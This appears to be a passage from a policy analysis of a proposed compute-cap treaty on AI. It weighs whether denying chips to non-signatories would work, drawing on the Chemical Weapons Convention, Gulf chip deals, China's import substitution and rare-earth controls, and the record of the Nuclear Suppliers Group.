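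The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simpler trade rule, which applies to materials with both civilian and military uses. Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, explain that it sorts chemicals into three schedules by risk. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient for chemical weapons that textile makers also use in dyeing. For the convention's first three years, parties could sell Schedule 2 chemicals to non-parties if the buyer's government certified how they would be used. Since 29 April 2000, the convention has banned all such sales to non-parties. Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in large quantities, remain available to non-parties with a certificate.

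A chip treaty could copy the convention's notice period and its grading by risk. But under the convention, exporters' and importers' figures for the same chemicals have often not matched, partly because countries understood "import" and "export" differently. The parties had to agree on definitions in 2008. A chip registry would need far more accurate records to enforce a low cap.

The convention now has 193 parties. Rautenbach and Kumar, who work for the organisation that implements it, write that the trade measures have effectively promoted universal membership, but they offer no evidence that separates the effect of the measures from other causes. Syria joined in 2013, more than thirteen years after the ban began, when the United States was threatening air strikes over a chemical attack. Egypt, Israel and North Korea were still not parties in 2023. All three have security reasons for staying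 out that probably matter more to them than the lost trade. The last column of the table describes this situation.

### Chips for the Gulf states

The United States has recently tried supplying chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia with conditions attached. In 2024, Belfield named both countries as large importers that might resent having to regulate advanced AI before they could buy chips. Neither deal was part of a treaty, but they give some idea of what importers will offer and what a supplier will ask for.

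In May 2025, the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to limit chip exports by country, and turned to deals with individual governments. That month it announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. According to the White House, the Emirates agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates, bring its national security rules closer to American ones, and protect American technology from diversion. Reuters reported a preliminary plan for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there.

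The export approvals for the two countries' own companies were much smaller. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the department called rigorous but did not describe in any detail. This makes it hard to judge how well anyone can check where the chips are or who uses them.

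The announced conditions concerned investment and keeping the technology out of the wrong hands, especially China's. They did not limit the size of training runs or give international inspectors a role. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 35,000 GB300s could reach the MIRI draft's cap in about eight hours, even if each were no faster than an H100.

The Gulf deals support part of Belfield's argument. Rich importers wanted chips enough to promise large sums of money and some changes to their rules. The United States didn't ask them to accept limits on what they could train, so we don't know whether they would have agreed.

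The deals could also make a later treaty harder to enforce. Once G42 and Humain have their chips, suppliers can threaten to withhold only future deliveries. The United States would keep more control over the chips that American companies operate in the Gulf.

### Haves and have-nots

Many governments would see a chip treaty as a way for a few rich countries to decide who may have advanced AI. Belfield expects critics to object, as they have to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that the agreement unfairly allows some states to possess a dangerous capability and forbids others from having it. They might also call it arrogant.

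Belfield replies mainly by comparing the Secure Chips Agreement with the export controls already in force. Those controls affect the whole world market, and Belfield argued in 2024 that they had enough support from both American parties to last. They also offered China no way to regain access to advanced chips. The agreement would loosen the restrictions for any state that could show it was complying, so even a state that disliked the conditions would know what it had to do.

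This is a reasonable answer to someone who expects strict export controls to continue anyway. It is less persuasive now that Washington has shown it will negotiate exceptions, because a government might hope to get a better deal on its own. It also leaves open who would write the conditions. Belfield thinks the International AI Agency would more likely consist of American allies without China. Under a separate Belfield proposal, the United States and its allies would build the most advanced AI together, and an outside country could meet every safeguard without having any part in that project.

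A compute cap would be fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect. The treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons, while members of a compute cap would give up the same training runs that they denied to others. But the MIRI draft would give the United States and China a veto over chip sales, and countries that already had advanced models and large data centres would start with an advantage.

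Barrett considers sanctions acceptable against free riders, but not necessarily against every state that stays out, because some have little interest in the problem the treaty addresses. The Montreal Protocol made its threat of sanctions fairer by paying developing countries' compliance costs, and by July 2007 rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to the Multilateral Fund. Belfield's agency would have to share access and benefits as well as inspect. If its richer members paid for poorer ones to use monitored data centres, a country without chips of its own could gain more by joining than it gave up.

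## The case that denial creates rival chip industries and invites retaliation

Sceptics agree that losing access to chips sets a country back at first, but they doubt that the setback lasts. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that "any single point of control will be circumvented". It notes that smugglers reportedly get banned chips to buyers and that developers such as DeepSeek have learned to train strong models with less hardware. It also argues that the AI race increasingly depends on how widely a country uses AI, not only on who builds the best model first.

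Only part of this is an argument against denying chips, because better algorithms would weaken a cap even if denial worked perfectly. Chatham House still supports limits on computing power. It suggests coordinating with allies on compute thresholds, identity checks on cloud customers, and limits on who can query powerful models.

A more troubling claim for a cap treaty is that denial helps to build the very chip industry that members want to prevent.

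### How a ban works as a subsidy

Import substitution means replacing imported goods with domestic ones. Governments usually encourage it with subsidies or tariffs, but another country's refusal to sell can have much the same effect.

Suppose an imported AI chip costs $30,000, and a domestic chip does half as much work for $20,000. Replacing one import would take two domestic chips, costing $40,000, so the domestic chipmaker could compete only by cutting its price to $15,000, which might be less than the chip costs to make. Once a ban stops the imports, the chipmaker can charge the full $20,000 and probably sell everything it produces. The ban is then worth at least $5,000 a chip to the company, at its customers' expense. Those customers also find faults and adapt their software to the new chips, which helps the company improve the next generation.

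Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell report in *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (Center for Strategic and International Studies) that the Chinese government pressed companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, but most preferred better foreign ones. Since 2014, the government has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into the industry. It wanted Chinese chips to meet 70% of the country's demand by the end of 2025, but they met only about 30%. Chinese makers of chipmaking tools did better, increasing their share of the home market from 10–15% before the controls tightened to 35% by 2025.

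*Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an essay in the journal American Affairs, argues that without American controls, Chinese chip factories would have remained reluctant to use inferior domestic tools, because they had to compete with the best factories abroad. An industry insider told the essay's author that the switch to Chinese tools was the "largest unforced technology transfer in history".

These figures fit the argument but don't prove it, because Beijing was also spending heavily and nobody can observe what that money would have achieved without the controls. The CSIS analysis adds that the toolmakers' gains probably came from equipment for older kinds of chips, which were not the controls' main target. Chinese companies seem to be guarding partly against future bans. If so, the threat of denial alone may start import substitution.

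The American think tank ITIF (2025) argues that controls on Huawei "backfired", because the company's share of the world market for telecoms equipment rose from 29% in early 2018 to 31% by 2024, while American firms lost more than $33 billion in sales to it. A rise of two percentage points is weak evidence that the controls helped Huawei, but it does show that they failed to cripple its telecoms business. However, telecoms equipment is easier to make without the most advanced chips than an AI data centre is.

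Resuming sales may not reverse a country's push to make its own chips. In January 2026, the United States began reviewing license applications for Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming denial. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that this did not appear to change China's push for its own chips. Beijing reportedly approved imports selectively, sometimes only for companies that also bought a minimum number of Chinese chips. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported that the licensed chips were still not shipping in September.

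This makes the sceptics' account of the problem more convincing than their solution. If Beijing will now protect its chipmakers whether or not foreigners sell, a new ban adds less protection than the example above suggests. However, Tang and Tran warn that each new condition on sales may shorten the period in which the target depends on foreign chips, and the controls are effective because of that dependence.

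A middle course would be to sell outsiders a limited number of weaker chips. Yao Xu and Li Chenyao write in Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) that a complete cutoff could speed up import substitution, while limits on volume and performance could keep competitors behind for a long time. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose similar quotas for outsiders. But every chip sold adds to the outsider's computing power, and under a treaty cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, even a small quota would be too large.

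Import substitution would also make access to chips a weaker inducement to join. In the earlier tipping-point example, a country that gained 7 from exceeding the cap joined once four of its five suppliers had joined, because it lost 2 for each supplier that refused to sell to it. If home-made chips could make up half of that loss, the country would stay out even if all five refused.

### Why most countries could not copy China

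China has an unusually large home market, many engineers and a government willing to fund the industry for decades. According to *Innovation under Pressure*, Huawei leads a network of roughly 2,000 companies, and about 30 organisations are working on advanced lithography. China has already put $150 billion into chips, which is more than the annual GDP of most countries. A state venture fund launched in late 2025 aims to raise up to a trillion yuan ($144 billion) for advanced technologies, including chips, and plans to wait 15 to 20 years for its returns.

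A chip industry needs many customers as well as money, because it has large fixed costs to spread across the chips it sells. Suppose that designing an AI chip and building a factory for it costs $20 billion, to be recovered over five years. If the country buys a million chips a year, the fixed cost is $4,000 per chip. If it buys 35,000 a year, the number of GB300s that the United States approved for each of G42 and Humain, the fixed cost is about $114,000 per chip. That is more than three times what an H100 cost in 2025, and it excludes the cost of manufacturing.

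A rich government might accept such prices for security. It would still need engineers, and it would need lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory that members would refuse to sell it. A large country such as India has more of what it would need, but it would start many years behind China. For most countries, then, denial creates a guaranteed market that no local company can serve.

If China stayed outside the treaty, a Chinese company might supply the chips that signatories withheld and grow from the extra sales. Researchers at Fudan University expect American gatekeeping to push the world towards two camps, one centred on the United States and the other forced to develop on its own.

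### China's rare-earth controls

An outsider can also retaliate by withholding something that members need. China, for example, refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in the strong magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. The chip industry also needs small amounts of them.

China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025 and announced much broader controls on 9 October. In *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), China claimed authority over goods made outside its borders. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese permit to export certain magnets, metal coatings for chipmaking, or parts containing them, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the item's value. Officials would have reviewed applications case by case if the goods were for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or for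 developing AI with potential military uses.

The ministry had borrowed much of this from Washington. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, noted that the technical thresholds were almost identical to those in American controls on China. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) pointed out that a rule covering companies at least half owned by a listed firm mirrored a recent American one. The ministry even justified its rules as necessary to prevent weapons proliferation.

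Trump and Xi soon reached a truce in South Korea. In November 2025, China suspended the October controls for a year, so the provisions on goods made abroad, which were due to start that December, never took effect. According to a timeline by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, the United States cut tariffs on Chinese imports and delayed some restrictions on Chinese subsidiaries.

This is probably the sceptics' best evidence about retaliation, because a supplier state postponed one of its own export controls within weeks of the threat. But the truce also covered many other issues, and the United States kept its main controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools.

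AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that Beijing extended the suspension by two months on 9 November 2026. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) describes the extension as a reminder of who controls the supply. By early December, China's main mineral controls were as follows.

| Chinese control | Status |
|---|---|
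| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Five more rare earths, processing technology and goods made abroad (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on selling dual-use goods to American military users (2024) | In force |

The truce came under strain in November 2026. On the 16th, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips abroad, and began to require licences to ship top chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Beijing asked for talks and threatened to retaliate if Washington persisted.

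Eight days later, China nevertheless extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, called this a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". Beijing has its own reasons to avoid escalation. In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls".

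Retaliation also invites import substitution. Each time Beijing threatens to withhold rare earths, other countries have more reason to build their own refineries. Frequent use may therefore shrink China's leverage, just as the sceptics expect to happen with chips.

### Whether other outsiders could retaliate

Few other non-signatories have comparable leverage. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could do even more damage to the chip industry, but they are supplier states, and members would have much less to withhold without them.

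The Gulf states could retaliate by withdrawing investment or cutting energy exports. According to the Fudan University paper, the United Arab Emirates has committed to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over a decade. Cancelling that investment would hurt, and American companies that expected the money would lobby against denial. However, members could find other investors more easily than they could replace China's refineries. An oil exporter could cut its sales, but it would lose income, and other producers would gain from the higher price.

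Most small importers could do little beyond complaining or buying elsewhere, so the risk of retaliation depends mainly on whether China joins. If it did, members would also control most of the world's refined rare earths and could withhold them from a non-signatory that tried to build its own chip industry.

### Whether the target would trust a later treaty

Third, sceptics worry that controls imposed for national advantage will make a safety treaty harder to negotiate. Chinese officials describe the present controls as an attempt to hold their country back. In July, the foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that China strongly opposes technological blockades in AI, according to Sputnik's *China Opposes Technical Blockade in AI* (2026). After the November rule, another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, accused the United States of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's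 *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

Any government subject to export controls would probably say such things in public, so they are weak evidence of what Beijing might accept. The worry is still reasonable. If the United States proposed a cap, Chinese officials would see that a country that had spent years trying to stay ahead of them was now asking them to stop, and planned to enforce the request with the same controls. They might also distrust the inspectors. Tang and Tran note that demands for information about who uses chips already raise counterintelligence concerns and can push a country to develop its own computing power. A treaty that tracked every chip would require even more information.

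So far, the controls have not prevented talks about safety. At the September 2026 summit, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). On 19 November, three days after the new chip rule, they agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). But neither country has accepted a limit on training, and a government gives up little by agreeing to talk with a side it distrusts.

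Belfield's reply that a treaty would offer states a way to join, unlike present controls, also applies here. Tang and Tran point out that Washington has not decided whether it wants to cap China's capability, slow its progress or merely influence how it develops. China therefore has no clear condition it could meet to end the controls. A cap treaty would state that condition and bind its members to the same limit, so it would differ in substance from containment.

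The reply depends on whether China believes the offer. Chatham House calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial", noting that Trump relaxed controls on some advanced chips while Congress pushed to tighten them. After watching this, China would want the treaty itself to guarantee supplies. Beijing's caution about the H200 suggests it might also value the chips less than suppliers expect. A small importing country that has never been a target of such controls should find the offer easier to believe, especially if members make it before they cut off sales.

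### What each view predicts

The three views of denial lead to different expectations about how outsiders will behave.

| | Suppliers can keep outsiders below the cap | Chips work as an inducement | Denial creates rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of an outsider with its own chip industry | Stays far below what imports would have provided | Stays low enough for the country to want imports | Grows slowly at first, then quickly as home production expands |
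| Response to an offer of chips | Buys as many as it can | Accepts limits in return | Restricts imports to protect its own chipmakers |
| Countries without a chip industry | Their stock of chips shrinks | They join | They turn to a rival supplier |
| Retaliation | Suppliers keep their controls | Both sides trade away their controls | Suppliers weaken their controls without getting limits on training |

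*Innovation under Pressure* predicts that by 2028 every new Chinese chip factory will probably be able to run with half its tools made in China, even without state support. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, is aiming for roughly 70% self-sufficiency by the same year, which the essay considers attainable in some areas. CSIS cites a forecast that Chinese companies will supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. However, CFR, an American think tank that favours keeping the controls, expects the best American AI chips to go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's best to 17 times as powerful by 2027.

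These forecasts could all come true. Chinese chipmakers' market share can rise just because imports fall. If China bought 900,000 foreign chips a year and made 100,000 equally powerful ones, the domestic share would be 10%. If a ban cut imports to 100,000, the domestic share would reach 50% even if China made no more chips than before. The comparison with Nvidia can mislead in the opposite direction, because Huawei could fall further behind while making more computing power every year. A better test is how much computing power China's own factories add each year, and whether that makes up for the lost imports.

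## What the Nuclear Suppliers Group achieved

For half a century, governments have tried to keep the means of building nuclear weapons from states that might want them. They coordinate mainly through the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose members are exporting countries. It is the closest precedent for denying chips to states outside a compute cap. Only ten states have ever acquired nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, gave them up. Researchers disagree about how much the suppliers did to keep that number low.

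### How the group works

In May 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied without requiring international inspections. American technology had helped India with reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used fuel. The United States responded by inviting Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany to agree on common rules for nuclear exports. The group had fifteen members by 1978, when it published its guidelines.

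The guidelines apply to a "trigger list" of goods made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors. An earlier exporters' group, the Zangger Committee, had devised this kind of list. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) says that selling anything on the list triggers safeguards, so the buyer must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. NSG members also promised restraint in selling plants for reprocessing or for enrichment, which concentrates the kind of uranium that bombs need. A state that wants a bomb must use one of these two methods to make the material for it.

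In 1992, after inspectors found that Iraq had built a secret weapons programme largely with goods from Western companies, the group began to control dual-use goods, which have industrial as well as nuclear uses. That year it also made full-scope safeguards a condition of new nuclear sales, so a buyer without nuclear weapons had to open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors, not only the imported ones.

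Dual-use sales are harder to judge. The buyer has to declare how and where it will use the goods, and the exporting government refuses if it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network* (Blackford 2005) explains that members tell one another about each refusal. This keeps a buyer from trying one member after another, and members are not supposed to profit from a sale that another member has turned down. Each government still makes its own decision, and those with weak intelligence services may not recognise a suspicious customer.

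The group decides everything by consensus, and its guidelines bind members only through their own national laws. McGoldrick writes in *The Road Ahead for Export Controls* that the group has no way to settle disputes about what the guidelines mean, or to punish or expel a member that breaks them.

### Fourteen years without a meeting

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) barely functioned for much of its history. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses newly released British government files to show that the NSG was incomplete in the 1970s and that its members finished building it only in the 1990s.

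France was the main obstacle because it refused to make full-scope safeguards a condition of sale. It had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered discriminatory. Other exporters could impose the condition on their own, but they risked losing business. McGoldrick notes that Argentina and Brazil gave lucrative contracts to suppliers that didn't insist on it. The Carter administration then turned to reprocessing and started a separate international study of nuclear fuel. Joseph Nye, the official responsible, told Stewart that this kicked the safeguards question "into the long grass". The full group did not meet between September 1977 and March 1991.

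Pakistan built its enrichment programme during that gap. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist, had taken designs for gas centrifuges from Urenco, a European enrichment company. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Pakistan then bought parts that the trigger list didn't cover, including inverters, which regulate the electricity supply to a motor. Lifts use inverters too, but only some inverters run at a high enough frequency for a centrifuge.

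British officials suspected as early as 1976 that Pakistan was looking for inverters. There were no NSG meetings where they could raise the matter, so they approached other governments individually. In October 1978 they listed five countries that made inverters and six more that might. They decided not to approach other countries that could probably make inverters, including the Soviet Union, China, India and Pakistan itself. Pakistan had working centrifuges by the end of that year.

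Stewart thinks the NSG would probably have coordinated controls on such goods much earlier if it had kept meeting. This might only have delayed Pakistan by a few years, not stopped it, since British officials believed Pakistan could make inverters at home.

Governments agreed quickly once they wanted to. A working group met four times in nine months and finished the dual-use list by February 1992. Iraq had given members a reason to act, the Cold War had ended, and France was joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Still, the list came almost eighteen years after India's test. A compute-cap treaty could face a similar delay if one important supplier held out at the start, and the MIRI researchers who want a cap don't think the world has that long.

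### The evidence that it worked

Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that supplier cartels largely explain why so few states have nuclear weapons. When many countries sell nuclear technology, a buyer can play them off against one another to get a better reactor, a lower price or looser inspections. A cartel prevents this by holding all its members to the same terms.

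Only great powers can pressure other exporters into forming a cartel, and intense rivalry gives them reasons to undermine one another instead. Gheorghe therefore expects nuclear weapons to spread fastest when several great powers compete fiercely, and slowest when there is only one.

To test this, Gheorghe identified who supplied 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants. He drew on sources in eight languages, documents from twenty archives and dozens of interviews. He then compared the numbers of suppliers and sales with the number of nuclear-armed states in three periods.

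| Period | Great powers | Nuclear market | New nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Two, in intense rivalry | Suppliers compete freely | 7 |
| 1975–1990 | Two, in milder rivalry | The NSG restricts sales | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | One | The NSG tightens its rules | 1, while South Africa disarms |

Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants also fell steeply after 1975. By 2014, Gheorghe counted only one country, Saudi Arabia, still seeking the ability to build a bomb at short notice.

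In one of three case studies of buyers, India benefited from competition among suppliers. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, who led India's nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow just as the United States was arranging to set up a reactor near Bombay. Indian officials then told the Americans about the benefits the Soviet Union could provide. India also told Britain that other countries were interested, and Britain supplied a more advanced reactor design than France had offered. By 1964 India was producing plutonium.

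South Korea started its nuclear weapons program too late to succeed. After the United States began reducing its forces in Asia, President Park Chung-hee sought reactors from Canada and a reprocessing plant from France. American analysts thought South Korea could have a bomb within ten years. In 1975 and 1976, the United States persuaded France to withdraw its offer in return for compensation, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea cancelled the French deal. The United States also threatened to end all nuclear trade with South Korea, including funding for reactors it had already sold. South Korea gave in to the pressure and had abandoned the attempt by 1981.

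Romania got further. It played suppliers off against one another through the 1960s and 1970s. In 1978 it bought shielded chambers, used for handling spent fuel, from a French company that asked for less intrusive inspections than its American competitor. France was already an NSG member. Romanian scientists used the chambers to extract plutonium in 1985. Gheorghe credits the stricter NSG of the 1990s with ending Romania's ambitions, but the overthrow of its dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, in 1989 may explain the change at least as well.

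Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, finds Gheorghe's argument persuasive but thinks other explanations fit the overall trend more easily. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gained support over the same decades, and governments added nuclear-weapon-free zones, a test-ban treaty and a UN requirement for every state to control sensitive exports. Suppliers also learned from experience. The United States promoted civilian nuclear technology abroad in the 1950s and only later discovered how easily buyers could misuse it. Either the stronger international rules or the suppliers' experience would have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, regardless of the balance of power.

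Gheorghe predicts that proliferation will rise again as China and Russia challenge the United States. Whether it does could distinguish between these explanations. In 2020, Early thought that a proper test would take another 10 to 20 years.

Gheorghe describes the NSG as a highly effective cartel from the mid-1970s, but Stewart found that it held no full meetings for most of the second period. The published guidelines may have been enough to discourage sales of the most dangerous plants. American pressure on individual suppliers probably mattered more, at least in South Korea's case. Only three new nuclear-armed states emerged after 1974, which is too few to show which cause was most important.

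Even so, the South Korean case is good evidence that denial can stop a particular country. South Korea could not easily replace what it had lost, and it depended on the United States for its defence and on both countries for its civilian reactors. A small importer of chips might be in a similar position, but China would not be.

### The evidence that it did not

Gheorghe assumes that most states need foreign help to make bomb material. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and a former US State Department adviser, thinks this stopped being true decades ago.

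Enriching uranium came to require far fewer people and much less space and electricity. The wartime American plant at Oak Ridge employed about 12,000 people, covered 44 acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. The blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp, who writes that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. In 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

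Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, traced the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries, drawing on formerly secret American and British government studies. He concluded that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters could control. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with only "a minimum of technical and human resources", which many developing countries could probably match today. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* puts the number at 13 of the 20.

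In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that the technological barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, but running a research programme remains difficult. Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have struggled because of their own political and bureaucratic institutions. Denying such countries technology can make those problems worse, so Kemp expects controls to matter, but only for a small number of states.

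If technology isn't the barrier, most states must have chosen not to build a bomb. Italy and Sweden both developed centrifuges, but neither built a bomb. Kemp thinks most governments value their economic and political ties more than a weapon they don't urgently need. He would therefore put more effort into reducing the threats that make states want the bomb and into making leaders ashamed to seek it.

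This evidence is stronger on what states can do than on what they would do if suppliers relaxed their controls. Iran, Libya and North Korea bought centrifuge technology abroad when, by Kemp's account, they might have developed it themselves. They presumably thought buying it would save time or reduce the risk of failure. Denial can remove those advantages, which might hinder a struggling programme a good deal but a competent one very little.

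### How sellers and buyers got round the rules

Khan provided the shortcut by selling centrifuge technology to other countries, using the contacts he had from buying parts for Pakistan's enrichment programme. Pakistan was not an NSG member. Its government has blamed the sales on rogue individuals, but Gheorghe notes that experts doubt this. Blackford found that Malaysia and South Africa, both linked to Khan's network, had failed to enforce export controls properly. Of the two, only South Africa was an NSG member.

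Iran and Libya came close to acquiring large enrichment plants before other governments found out, even though both had full-scope safeguards agreements. Libya gave up its programme after a ship bringing it centrifuge parts was intercepted. Iran kept its programme, and North Korea became a nuclear-armed state. Many of Khan's associates were arrested or went out of business, but the designs remained in circulation. Blackford warned that Khan's customers might one day become sellers too.

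The A.Q. Khan network shows how leakage through a non-member can defeat controls that members mostly respect. Denial had not stopped Pakistan from building an enrichment industry, which then supplied other countries. Blackford and Gheorghe both see a partial success here too, because without the NSG, Iran and Libya might have bought openly from established exporters. Since the 1970s, NSG members have sold no enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries that didn't already have them.

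For a compute cap, the equivalent of Pakistan would be a country that learned to make AI chips under an embargo and then exported them, and China is the obvious candidate.

The NSG has also made an exception for a country its members wanted as a partner. In 2008, the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from the requirement for full-scope safeguards. India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its nuclear test had led to the group's creation. McGoldrick attributes the American decision to strategic and commercial interests. The group works by consensus, so every member had to accept the exemption.

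Russia had already weakened the rule. The 1992 agreement allowed members to honour existing contracts and supply goods essential for operating existing facilities safely. In the late 1990s, Russia justified new sales to India by citing a general cooperation agreement from 1988, which contained no commitment to supply anything. In 2001 it sent fuel for India's Tarapur reactors on safety grounds. The United States objected to both but later sought a much broader exception of its own.

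McGoldrick objects that India received the same benefits as states in the treaty without taking on their obligations. A similar exemption would especially harm a compute cap that used access to chips as an incentive to join, because other governments might wait for their own exemption.

A full member can also break the rules. When China joined the NSG in 2004, it declared that it had supplied Pakistan with one reactor at Chashma and had just agreed to supply another. It claimed that a 1991 agreement with Pakistan covered both. China later cited the same agreement for its plans to build more reactors at Chashma, which its 2004 declaration had not mentioned. McGoldrick considers this a clear violation. Pakistan had no full-scope safeguards and, after the Khan affair, a record he calls "appalling".

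The other members could do little about China's sales to Pakistan. Some commentators wanted to expel China, but the group had no procedure for it, and McGoldrick thought expulsion would serve no purpose because China had taken decades to join the non-proliferation system. Washington's exemption for India had probably also made its objections less persuasive. In 2019, Gheorghe was still citing the sales as a sign that the cartel was weakening.

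The reactors were less dangerous than China's disregard for the rule, because a reactor cannot produce bomb material without a reprocessing plant. A supplier that broke a chip embargo could do more direct harm, because a single shipment might provide enough chips for a forbidden training run.

### How chips differ from centrifuges

Many proposals for governing AI borrow from nuclear policy. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do so and found that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, since we can also learn from nuclear policies that would not work for AI. Several of these works compare chips to uranium or plutonium. The differences between chips and centrifuges affect how much of the NSG's record would apply to chips.

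| | Centrifuge enrichment | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | Many countries can make the parts | A few companies dominate each stage |
| Obsolescence | A design from the 1960s still works | Old chips fall behind the frontier but can still exceed a fixed cap |
| Civilian demand | Few countries want their own plant | Most large economies want chips |
| Making the old technology at home | Perhaps $20 million for a small plant | Billions of dollars and many scarce inputs |
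| What the user ends up with | Material for a limited number of bombs | A model that anyone with the file can copy |

Denial should be easier for AI chips than for nuclear equipment because fewer suppliers are involved. Britain had to consider more than twenty countries as possible sources of inverters alone, whereas AI chips depend on a handful of companies such as TSMC and ASML. By about 2010, when McGoldrick wrote, the NSG had grown from seven members to 46, and he expected their wider range of interests to make consensus harder. A chip embargo could start with a much smaller group of suppliers.

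Kemp argues, according to Nextgov, that the technology needed for nuclear weapons has stayed the same while countries have become more capable. Chips keep improving, which helps members keep outsiders away from the frontier. But outsiders would eventually be able to reach a fixed limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP, much as developing countries became able to build centrifuges.

Export rules are also harder to maintain when products change quickly. The Zangger Committee has revised its trigger list roughly every four years since 1978, and a list of AI chips would probably need more frequent changes. The NSG found it hard to agree even on formalizing its existing practice. In 2004, President George W. Bush proposed a formal ban on selling enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries without them. Members had already avoided such sales for decades, but they took four years to produce a draft and had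 still not adopted it when McGoldrick wrote.

Denying chips is more expensive than denying enrichment and reprocessing technology because civilian demand for chips is greater. Gheorghe's data include only 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, whereas the Emirati plan alone involved up to 500,000 chips a year. A country that wants nuclear power can buy fuel without owning an enrichment plant, and McGoldrick thinks that offering to supply fuel and take it back after use would discourage new plants better than refusals do. The closest equivalent for AI would be to rent countries outside the agreement time on monitored chips. Without such an offer, members would be denying chips that hospitals, banks and software companies want, and their own chipmakers would lose many more sales than enrichment companies did.

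The demand for chips also gives members more to bargain with. South Korea gave way partly because it wanted civilian reactors, and far more countries want chips than reactors.

The greatest advantage of chip denial over nuclear controls is that chips are so hard to make. Kemp's centrifuge plant would cost less than a thousandth of the public money that China has put into its chip industry. This comparison is partly unfair, because China is trying to build a whole modern industry and an outsider might settle for something much cruder. But even older chips require a factory with hundreds of specialised processes.

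Finding a hidden stock of chips may be no easier than finding a centrifuge plant. Hatz notes that chips, unlike uranium, aren't radioactive. The 100 H100s that could reach the MIRI draft's cap in about four months would draw only about 70 kilowatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. A diesel generator could power them, as it could a small centrifuge plant. If the cap were 10²⁷ FLOP instead, a non-signatory would need a thousand times as much computing to reach it, and probably a cluster that satellites could spot.

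Hatz points out that trained models have no real nuclear parallel. Each bomb uses up some of a state's enriched uranium, and another state that wants a bomb needs its own material. Pakistan became a nuclear-armed state and, through Khan, helped one other state. But a non-signatory that completed a forbidden training run could publish the model for everyone.

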